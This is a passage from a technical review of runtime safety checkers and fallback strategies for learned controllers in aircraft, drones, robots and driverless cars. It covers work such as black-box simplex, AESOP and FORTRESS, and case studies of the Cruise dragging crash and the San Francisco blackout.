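The tables are also too big for much of the certified hardware on aircraft. In 2016, Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table, which cut storage by a factor of about 1,000. In simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table. But simulations can't cover every encounter, and nobody could tell by inspecting the network what it would advise in the rest.

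In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. One requirement was that the network should advise a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved that many of the requirements held for every input in a stated range, found inputs that broke others, and ran out of time on a few.

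It was an early landmark in neural network verification, and newer solvers answer most of the same questions in seconds. But each proof covered only a single piece of advice. An encounter involves a long series of these, and each one changes the geometry for the next. No proof covered the whole series, so a network could meet every requirement on the list and still steer a drone into another aircraft.

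Later research analysed whole encounters. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer combined network solvers with a method that tracks every state the two aircraft could reach. They proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X prevent collisions as long as the aircraft's movements stay within set bounds, and showed that looser bounds could allow unsafe encounters. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the original ACAS Xu networks in this way. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight.

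Those networks imitated an early prototype, so the collisions aren't evidence against the tables in the finished system. The collisions do show how much work verifiers have to do when the menu is weak. It took five years to discover that some of the most studied neural networks in the field could fail at their main task, even though each had only five numbers as input, far fewer than a selector that uses camera images.

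### AESOP: keeping the options open while a language model thinks

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a framework for drones and other fast-moving robots in which a language model selects the recovery action. The framework is meant to keep the safety proof valid whichever action the model selects. It is designed for dangers that a flight controller has no variable for, such as a fire on a rooftop where a delivery drone is physically able to land.

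Before deployment, engineers define several *recovery regions*, such as a spare landing site or a holding zone. Once the drone is inside a region, it must always have a permissible command that keeps it there. A landed drone meets this condition easily. The engineers also store embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what the drone saw on ordinary flights.

The system then runs as follows.

1. At each time step, a small language model turns a description of the current scene into an embedding. A fast detector compares it with the stored ones and raises an alarm if nothing similar turns up. The usual threshold is the score that 95% of ordinary scenes stay below.
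2. Meanwhile, the flight controller uses *model predictive control*, which means that it plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. It plans one path to the destination and one to each recovery region it is keeping available. All the paths begin with the same command.
3. An alarm wakes a larger language model. It reads a description of the scene and decides whether to carry on or go to one of the regions.
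4. While it works, the drone follows commands that the recovery paths have in common. In practice it tends to slow down and descend.
5. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its flight or commits to the chosen region.

Step 4 depends on two constraints in the planning problem. Let T be the number of steps in the planning horizon and K the longest time, in steps, that the large model can take to answer. For every pair of recovery options i and j, the commands must agree during the wait, and each path must end in its own region Xᵢ:

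uⁱ(t), …, uⁱ(t+K) = uʲ(t), …, uʲ(t+K)

xⁱ(t+T+1) ∈ Xᵢ

Because the drone does the same thing during the wait whichever option the model will choose, waiting can't rule any of them out.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the controller can find a valid plan at the start, the drone never breaks its limits on position, speed and commands, and at least one recovery region is always within reach. They also prove that if the language model then chooses a region within K steps, the drone reaches that region within T+1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

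The proof reuses plans. After the drone carries out the first command of a valid plan, the remaining commands still form a valid plan. If the plan needs to be longer, the controller adds one more command that keeps the drone inside the recovery region. Such a command exists by the definition of a recovery region. The proof assumes that the drone moves exactly as the controller's model predicts.

In simulation, a planning horizon of 4 seconds and a wait of up to 1.5 seconds gave the drone 4.1 seconds to reach the chosen region. It did so in all 500 test runs. An earlier planner that kept recovery paths available but didn't allow for the wait succeeded in 23% of runs, and one that started planning a recovery only after the model answered succeeded in 15%. The comparison is good evidence that a slow selector needs a controller designed around its delay. The 100% success rate follows from the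 theorem, since the simulated drone met the theorem's assumptions.

None of this shows that the drone went to the right place, because a run counted as a success if the drone reached the region the language model had chosen, even if the choice was poor. In a separate test on written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 judged whether an anomaly called for a fallback. It was right 90% of the time when it reasoned step by step, but it chose to carry on in 11% of the dangerous cases. Current models would probably do better, but the test didn't score which fallback the model chose, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of these choices needs further analysis.

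AESOP's theorem guarantees that the controller can reach every region on the menu within its own limits, so the model can't make a wrong choice in that respect. The theorem doesn't cover hazards such as fires, crowds and parked vehicles, which may make one region safe and another deadly. Only the language model can tell those regions apart, which is why the system includes one. Tests of similar selectors on boats, and of *AutoAgent0* on simulated roads, give more direct evidence of how well such models choose.

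The theorem also doesn't cover anomalies that the detector misses. On simulated driving scenes, the best embedding detector reached about 94% accuracy when given a correct list of the objects in view, but only 70% when given the output of a real object detector. Part of the drop came from using an object detector trained on photographs on computer-generated images, but if an anomaly were missed, the larger model would not be run.

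The bound K on how long the model takes to answer is another weak point. In hardware tests, a real drone using GPT-3.5 diverted to a second landing pad when another drone was on the first, diverted to a holding zone when both were occupied, and ignored a harmless keyboard on the ground. But GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to answer through the cloud, about twice the wait assumed in the simulation. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s would travel more than 280 m. A longer wait forces the robot to start slowing down earlier or drop some options from the menu. Newer or smaller models may answer sooner, but a lost network connection can still keep the answer from arriving in time. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the system should do if the answer is late.

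### Gaps in the menu

The obvious objection to a menu is that engineers can't list a response to a situation they haven't imagined. Hodge and colleagues point out that an autonomous system's operating environment may be underspecified or even unknown at design time.

Control theory makes the objection precise. Hobbs and colleagues define the *viability kernel* as the largest set of states that some permissible controller could keep safe. If V is this set, the gap in a menu is

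V \ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ)

which contains every state from which the system could still be saved, but not by anything on the list. The car with a 15 m gap and an occupied lane next to it may be in such a state. Neither braking nor swerving will work, but braking while edging onto the verge might.

Defenders of the menu propose covering the gap with a last-resort action. This ensures that the system always has something to do, but it makes the system safe only where the action's own recoverable set fills the gap. In the car's case, the last resort would be to brake anyway. The car would still hit the obstacle, but with a fifth of its original energy, which is much better than doing nothing. If engineers had an action with a recoverable set large enough to fill the gap, they would hardly need the rest of the menu.

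A better reply is that the monitor can keep the system out of the gap. If the fallback starts before the state leaves R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ, some action on the menu still works. A short menu therefore causes earlier interruptions rather than crashes, just as a weak backup controller does in the simplex architecture. This argument holds for dangers that develop as the model predicts, such as a hillside on the map. It fails when the state jumps, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, or when damage shrinks every recoverable set at once.

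Each added action helps less than the last. After flight tests of an earlier five-path system, Trombetta (2016) compared its escapes with mathematically optimal ones in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*. He concluded that three paths could be enough if all three included a climb. But an engine failure that prevented the aircraft from climbing would then affect all three. An added action is useful if it still works when the others fail, and this is a better way to judge a menu than counting its actions.

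Engineers know roughly which failures to plan for with terrain, but often not on a city street, where the safest place to go may be one that nobody marked in advance. Systems such as FORTRESS address this by having learned models propose recovery goals on the spot.

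## The case for a recovery generated by a learned model

A delivery drone may find a crane on the roof that engineers approved for landing. No menu of preapproved actions covers every such situation, so a learned model that can propose an action to suit the scene is appealing.

Supporters argue that a learned model can generate the recovery even though nobody can prove in advance what it will propose, because a checker can examine each proposal as it arrives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating *capability* from *authority*. A learned controller proposes actions, but they affect the machine only if the runtime assurance around the controller allows them. That paper applies the idea to the main controller and keeps a formally justified fallback behind it, while other designs apply it to the fallback too.

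Checking one plan also takes far less work than verifying a controller in advance. Seven robots on a flat floor, each with two coordinates for position and two for velocity, have a combined state of 28 numbers. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁸ possible states, and advance verification would have to account for all of them. A check at run time starts from the robots' current state. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, adds that new surroundings make advance verification even harder, because the positions of obstacles become part of the state.

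### Black-box simplex

The black-box simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues relies on plans that are *permanently safe*. If the system follows such a plan and then repeats its last command forever, it never breaks a safety limit, as long as disturbances stay within the assumed bounds. For example, a car's plan might be to pull over to the side of the road, ending with the command to stay stopped.

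The system always stores one permanently safe plan. At each time step:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller, which may be an unverified neural network, proposes a complete plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe.
3. The checker predicts where the plan would lead. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
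4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the system keeps repeating it.

When all goes well, the checker accepts a new plan at every step, so the main controller stays in charge and the system never reaches the recovery part of any plan.

The safety proof is a short induction. Let xᵢ be the state at step i and sᵢ the stored plan.

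- **Start.** s₀ is permanently safe from x₀.
- **Step.** Suppose sᵢ is permanently safe from xᵢ. The checker either keeps it or replaces it with another plan that is permanently safe from xᵢ. The system carries out the first command and arrives at xᵢ₊₁, which must be within the limits. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from there, so it can serve as sᵢ₊₁.

Every state is therefore safe, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof would hold even if the checker rejected everything and the system followed its first plan forever. To show that the system can also be useful, Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out, the backup always finds one, and the checker always accepts it. A better learned backup makes interruptions to the main controller rarer, but the safety proof doesn't depend on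 the backup's quality.

The proof depends on an initial safe plan, which is easy to supply when a system starts calmly. The robots in one case study start at rest, so their first plan is to stay there, and the F-16s in the other can circle clockwise forever. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van into the path of a car's stored plan, that plan is no longer safe and the induction no longer holds. A learned model might still find a way around her, and the checker might confirm it in time, but the theorem guarantees neither. Sudden changes like this also defeat a menu, and a generator may handle them better, but without the guarantee that made it acceptable.

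The checker also needs an accurate model of how the system moves. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this an unusual burden, since conventional control theory also requires an accurate model. If the model's error has a known bound, the checker can compute every state the system might reach instead of following a single path. For the seven robots, this computation took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

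In the robot tests, both controllers were conventional optimisers, which the researchers made unreliable by stopping their calculations early. Twelve robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side. The checker rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The F-16 tests used versions of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance neural networks as the backup. Engineers had designed these networks for two aircraft. The simulated aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points on its edge, and the checker required them to stay 1,500 feet apart.

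| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on long detours, which black-box simplex shortened. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed. Changing the required distance between aircraft meant changing one number in the checker, whereas the original system would have needed new tables and retrained networks.

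This is strong evidence that a good checker can make unreliable networks safe, but the setting was favourable. Each plan covered all the aircraft, so the checker could use the planned actions of every one. A driverless car has no plan for the lorry behind it, so its checker must allow for everything the lorry might do and will reject more plans as a result. The F-16 checks also assumed no gusts or sensor errors. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. A late check doesn't endanger the aircraft, because they continue with the stored plan, but if the checks are always late, the learned backup provides no benefit.

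### Safety filters and shielding

*Predictive safety filters* also keep a checked plan in reserve. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have an optimiser search for a series of N commands that keeps the system within its limits and ends in a known safe set S. Among the series that qualify, it picks the one whose first command u₀ is closest to the learned controller's command u_L:

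minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖, subject to x_N ∈ S and all limits on the way

If u_L is safe, it passes through unchanged. If the search fails, the system continues with the plan from the last successful search.

Here the optimiser generates the recovery, but it may use a learned model of the system's motion. The filter then surrounds the predicted path with a widening tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, so safety becomes probabilistic. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second search with relaxed limits, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original search works.

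*Model predictive shielding*, Bastani's method, leaves more of the recovery to learning. In its backup, a recovery policy brings the robot to a state where it can rest safely, such as standing upright, and a simple verified controller keeps it there. Before each command from the main policy, the shield runs a simulation to check whether the backup could still bring the robot to rest within N steps. This check allows any recovery policy, including a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties.

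Bastani trains the recovery policy from states that the main policy reaches in simulation, and rewards it for getting to a safe resting state. This partly addresses the concern that a model used only in emergencies will keep getting unfamiliar inputs, because it is trained on emergencies. But the training covers only emergencies that the simulator can produce, and Bastani assumes known dynamics and accurate perception of obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relaxes the assumption about dynamics by using a statistical model that learns them from data and estimates its own uncertainty. It gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

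### FORTRESS: finding somewhere to go

All these checks assume that someone can write down what counts as unsafe. This is easy for a minimum distance between aircraft, but harder for a rule like "don't land near a rooftop party". *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tests FORTRESS, a system for drones and a walking robot that uses learned models to find places to go and to recognise dangers on the way. FORTRESS does the slow computation before anything goes wrong.

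During normal operation, a vision-language model receives a camera image and a request such as "point to empty, horizontal building roofs", and returns points in the image. The system uses depth measurements to convert these points into positions in space, which it stores as possible goals. Some of these goals are bad because the model also marks roofs with people or cars on them.

A reasoning model also lists ways in which the surroundings could be dangerous, such as "near human" or "high temperature". As in AESOP, the system works with embeddings, here of each danger φ and of many scenes known to be safe. The distance between a scene ω and a danger is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

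d(ω, φ) = 1 − cos(e_ω, e_φ)

FORTRESS sets a threshold Δ for each danger so that a chosen share of the safe scenes, such as 95%, are at least Δ away from it. It treats a new scene as dangerous if the scene's distance from a danger, d(ω, φ), is less than Δ. In one test, it accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder as a possible worker injury.

When a monitor triggers the fallback, a conventional *reach-avoid* planner looks for a path that reaches a stored goal and avoids both obstacles and flagged areas. For each candidate path τ, it considers the worst point x and the worst hazard h, and tries to make that worst case as mild as possible:

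min over τ of [max over h and x of θₕ(x)]

The function θₕ(x) is positive where x is too dangerous, so the planner accepts a path only if θₕ(x) is zero or less at every point along it. If no path to one goal qualifies, the planner tries another goal. Ganai and colleagues prove that a drone following an accepted path stays out of the flagged areas if its tracking error has a known bound and the planner leaves enough margin. The proof doesn't cover dangers the system fails to flag.

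Such omissions are hard to rule out because FORTRESS calibrates its thresholds only on safe scenes, which limits false alarms for each danger but puts no bound on missed dangers. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes caught and the share of safe scenes accepted. Guessing would score 0.5. The boat and car scenes were synthetic, and the robot data came from an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction.

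| Method | Boat | Car | Walking robot | Dangers caught on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 59% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 51% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 100% |

FORTRESS reached at least 0.90 in each setting, but with a different embedding model each time. The best one for boats, which an engineer might have chosen from the synthetic tests, missed 41% of the dangers around the robot on real hardware. Asking a reasoning model about each scene caught more of the robot's dangers, but it also raised more false alarms and took about three seconds per question, compared with 0.011 seconds for an embedding check. The reasoning models date from early 2025, so this trade-off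 has probably improved since.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found safe plans for landing a drone on a roof more than 90% of the time. It did better than a planner adapted from AESOP, which avoided physical obstacles but planned paths close to a fire engine and a party. It also did better than a method that stayed four metres from every object and therefore often found no path. But Ganai and colleagues gave all three methods the same learned goal-finder, so the comparison shows the value of recognising dangers on the way and provides little evidence on whether generated goals are better than a list prepared by engineers.

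FORTRESS also keeps some of the menu, since people write the general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof, and the learned model finds places that fit them. This division of labour is sensible, but the system still can't handle a situation that calls for a strategy nobody wrote down. When dangers occupied every roof in the simulation, FORTRESS had no plan, so a real drone would still need a last-resort action.

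### The cost of thinking time

On the drone's small onboard computer, the models took the following times on average.

| Task | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible goals | Beforehand | 5.8 s |
| List possible dangers | Beforehand | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Calibrate the thresholds | Beforehand | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check a scene for danger | During the fallback | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | During the fallback | 1.28 s |

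A hovering drone can usually wait 1.28 seconds for a recovery plan. A car at 15 m/s would travel about 19 m in that time, slightly more than the 18.75 m it needs to stop in the earlier braking example, so waiting for the plan before braking would roughly double its stopping distance. If it braked at once, it would have slowed to about 7 m/s by the time the plan arrived, and a plan made for a car at 15 m/s might no longer suit it.

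A faster computer would help, and so would storing a checked plan and following it until a better one passes, as black-box simplex does. Goals prepared in advance, however, can go out of date. The car would travel 87 m in the 5.8 seconds that the vision-language model needs to find goals, and an empty space could fill up by then. In simulation, FORTRESS therefore keeps checking for objects as the drone flies and plans again if its goal becomes unsafe. This works if the object detectors pick up the change soon enough.

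### Learned recovery without a checker

A checker that simulates an intact aircraft may reject the command that would save a damaged one. A controller that learns from the aircraft's actual responses avoids this problem, which is the best argument for leaving the checker out.

Reinforcement learning provides some encouraging evidence. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, trained neural networks to balance an inverted pendulum, with a large penalty for any command that would take the pendulum out of the recoverable set. When they tested these networks without a checker from 1,000 random starting positions, none gave such a command. Other networks had trained behind a filter that replaced each unsafe command with a safe one, and learned only from the replacements. These networks gave an unsafe command in all 1,000 runs. A model that has never learned from its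 own mistakes may therefore be poorly suited to working without a checker.

NASA has tested a learned response to damage on a real aircraft, a heavily modified F-15. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces, and small neural networks added corrections. The networks' weights changed in flight whenever the aircraft's response differed enough from the desired one, so they could adapt without a diagnosis of the damage. A pilot still decided where to fly, and the networks helped the aircraft respond properly.

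In one series of flights, the computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Pulling back on the stick then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots rated the aircraft in close formation. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) reports that pitch control generally improved with the networks on, and in one case the unwanted roll fell by about 30%. But one pilot experienced a side-to-side oscillation in two of his three tests and rated roll control 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Overall, the networks brought no consistent improvement.

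Part of the explanation was a safety feature that made the networks ignore small errors so that they wouldn't keep adjusting to noise. The errors during the oscillation were small enough to be ignored. The pilots also got better with practice, which left less for the networks to improve. Without the networks, one pilot rated precise flying with the frozen surface 5 on his first attempt and a better 3 on a later one.

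A second series made the aircraft less stable in pitch, and the networks did better. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which indicates how far a control loop is from instability. At the most severe setting flown with the networks on, the margin was 46 degrees, compared with 17 degrees without them. But when the pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre, the networks' weights kept changing in a way that reduced another stability margin and could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. The networks had learned to reduce errors in the aircraft's response, but they received no measurement of its stability margins.

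When NASA flew these networks, safety monitors in the main flight computers could disengage them and return to conventional control. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the networks ran on a single computer with no duplicate, so a fault might suddenly push a control surface to its limit and keep it there.

Like a simplex monitor that waits for a violation, the original monitor disengaged the networks only when the aircraft went outside fixed limits. Engineers tested it by injecting a fault that pitched the nose up. The monitor tripped at 6g, too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never tripped. A new monitor, called a floating limiter, kept the peak in the pitch test to about 2.3g.

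The monitors rarely had to intervene in flight. Slides by Bosworth report that turbulence and sensor noise didn't harm the learning, and that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. This is a good record, but the learning had limited authority, was supervised, and followed failures that engineers had chosen and could switch off.

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes follow-on work aimed at improving the networks. It reports that the earlier flights showed potential benefits after destabilising damage, little or no improvement after control-surface failures, and a tendency towards oscillations that involved the pilot. NASA also planned further adaptive research on an F/A-18, including the use of engine thrust to help control the aircraft. The F-15 flights gave reasonable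 grounds for more research, but they didn't show that a learned controller could safely control a damaged aircraft on its own.

### What is lost without a checker

When a checker rejects a learned model's bad proposal, the system misses an opportunity. Without a checker, the system carries out the bad proposal, and only tests can show how rarely this happens. A model that completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level, and even this assumes that real emergencies resemble the tests. Engineers would also have to repeat the tests after every retraining, because an update that improves average performance may make some rare response worse.

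Without a checker, the system also has no signal that it should switch to another option. When a plan is rejected, black-box simplex continues with its stored plan and FORTRESS tries another goal. If nothing checks the model's output, the controls cannot distinguish a good output from a bad one. Engineers can add limits on commands, as NASA did, but those limits are a simple checker.

A checker that relies on the same faulty sensors as the learned model may approve the model's mistakes, a problem discussed in a later section. If damage has made the checker's own model of the system badly wrong, and the default action will certainly fail, an unchecked attempt may be the best choice, but only as a last resort after the checked options have run out.

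### Handing control back

Learning can also help after the recovery, when the system has to decide whether to resume normal operation. In the original simplex architecture, the backup controller kept running after a switch until someone re-enabled the main one. The neural simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues uses a verified backup for the recovery action and returns control to a learned main controller after retraining it.

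While the backup is in control, the learned controller runs in *shadow mode*, proposing commands that the system simulates but the machine doesn't carry out. The controller receives a large penalty for commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set and rewards for useful safe ones, so it can learn to avoid dangerous commands without the machine executing them.

The system returns control only when another switch is unlikely soon. In one version, it simulates the retrained controller for several steps and checks that none would trigger the backup. Another version requires extra distance from danger. Phan and colleagues tested it on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, but it returns control only when nothing is within 0.81 m. A poor return rule can cause needless switching,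 but it can't make the rover unsafe, because the monitor still checks every command.

The rover made 10,000 trips through a field of obstacles and switched to the backup in 456 of them. The researchers then tested the learned controller without the backup, before and after retraining it, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
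|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have triggered the backup | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The retraining concentrated on situations where the controller had gone wrong, and it helped more than three million extra steps of ordinary training did. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the test is weaker evidence of how the controller would cope somewhere new. The eight remaining failures are also a reason to keep the monitor after retraining. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* also used neural simplex, and in its microgrid simulations retraining was effective in preventing further violations by the neural controller.

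Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the device can't remove insulin it has already given, so the backup switches the pump off. They deliberately undertrained the neural controller, and it triggered the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs. After retraining, it didn't trigger the backup in any of the rest of the 10,000 runs.

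Switching the pump off protects the patient from low blood sugar, the only danger the backup's guarantee covers. But a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, so the device has to resume treatment or get help from someone who can.

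## Is stopping always safe? Evidence from driverless cars

A stopped car, like a switched-off insulin pump, may be safe only for a while. A lane that is harmless to stop in at noon may be an ambulance's only route five minutes later, so city streets are a severe test of a fallback that always stops the car.

### How the rules define a safe stop

The most widely used definition of a minimal risk condition comes from SAE J3016, SAE International's classification of automated driving. Any stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash can qualify, wherever the car stops and however it gets there. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk needn't be minimal in any objective sense.

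The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add to the definition a minimum that any such stop must achieve. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that this affects how regulators should classify a car. At level 4 of the SAE scale, the automated system must handle its own fallback, while at level 3 it can rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

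UN Regulation 157 is much more specific, and covers systems that drive a car on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must switch on its hazard lights and slow down in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². This is close to a fixed recovery action. Later amendments allow a small set of actions by letting suitably equipped cars change lanes to reach a better stopping place.

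ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard, covers two types of stop. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane, and in an in-lane stop, it follows the lane as it brakes. A second part of the standard, still in draft, covers stopping on the shoulder. A straight stop needs little more than working brakes, while a shoulder stop needs steering and a good view of the surroundings, so the choice depends heavily on what still works on the car.

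The UN's newest rules, which went to its vehicle-regulation forum in 2026, cover automated driving systems in general. They set safety goals and require the manufacturer to show, with a safety case and tests, that its system meets them. The manufacturer can therefore use a fixed stop, a menu of recovery actions or a learned planner if it can justify the choice.

Some rules also restrict when a stopped car may drive on. Kröger and Brettin (2026) report in *Automated vehicles* that the EU's regulation lets a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires human involvement. In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and can accept one or choose among several. Kröger and Brettin found few details on how the operator should decide, and almost nothing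 on what to do with a vehicle that still has the fault.

### When pulling over is worth the risk

A minimal risk manoeuvre can be dangerous. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called minimal risk if the vehicle ignores its surroundings. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They found that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions.

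Kröger and Brettin cite earlier research that judges such stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. A simple formula combines these. Let m be the expected harm from the manoeuvre itself, r the expected harm per minute of standing in the chosen place, and T the number of minutes until the car leaves. If the fallback starts f times a year, the expected harm per year is

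H = f(m + rT)

For a single fallback, pulling over is better than stopping in the lane if

m_pull − m_lane < (r_lane − r_pull)T

Moving to the roadside adds some danger, but it avoids the danger of standing in the lane. Pulling over is therefore worth more when help will take a long time to arrive. However, the car has to know that the route to the roadside is safe.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and a report on its dealings with regulators from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman used both to reconstruct the crash.

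| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would have avoided contact |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
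| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi's first stop came too late to prevent the collision, but it should then have stayed still. Instead, it moved again after a twentieth of a second because its software was meant to clear the road after certain collisions. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, but here it caused a second accident.

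In the formula, m_pull was very large, but the software treated it as small. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its body partly hid her from the lidar sensors, which contributed to the software misjudging where she was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have detected a problem.

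The crash is evidence against any rule that always prefers pulling over to stopping in the lane, and against relying solely on the vehicle's own assessment of whether it is safe to move after a collision. The robotaxi had what the earlier section on menus called a weak menu. Stopping in place was safe but pulling over was not, so safety depended on whether the selector assessed the scene correctly.

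A learned model might have helped if it had recognised the legs in the camera image or connected the struck pedestrian's disappearance with the bump that followed. But a learned selector that received only the false side-impact label would probably have pulled over too. A few seconds earlier, the car had kept accelerating while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because a learned model wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

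A simple rule to wait for remote confirmation before moving would have been more reliable. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that waiting would have avoided the drag entirely. The wait might have been short, because remote staff had a video and audio connection within about five seconds of the impact. By then, the car was already pulling over.

Cruise's fix was also to keep the car still. It recalled 950 vehicles, and NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, records Cruise's statement that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the October crash. California had by then suspended Cruise's driverless permit. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, shows that the pull-over was central to the dispute with California, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused the company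 of not disclosing it.

One crude safeguard, the degraded mode, did work. It responded to the spinning wheel without recognizing that a person was under the car. Koopman reports that without that response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### The San Francisco blackout

Two years later, the problem was that cars stayed still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo also acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

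During the blackout, some cars stopped before the intersection with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of it and drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). The fullest public account comes from a city hearing in March 2026. According to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking crews on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

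Three separate design decisions contributed, and each affects a different part of the formula.

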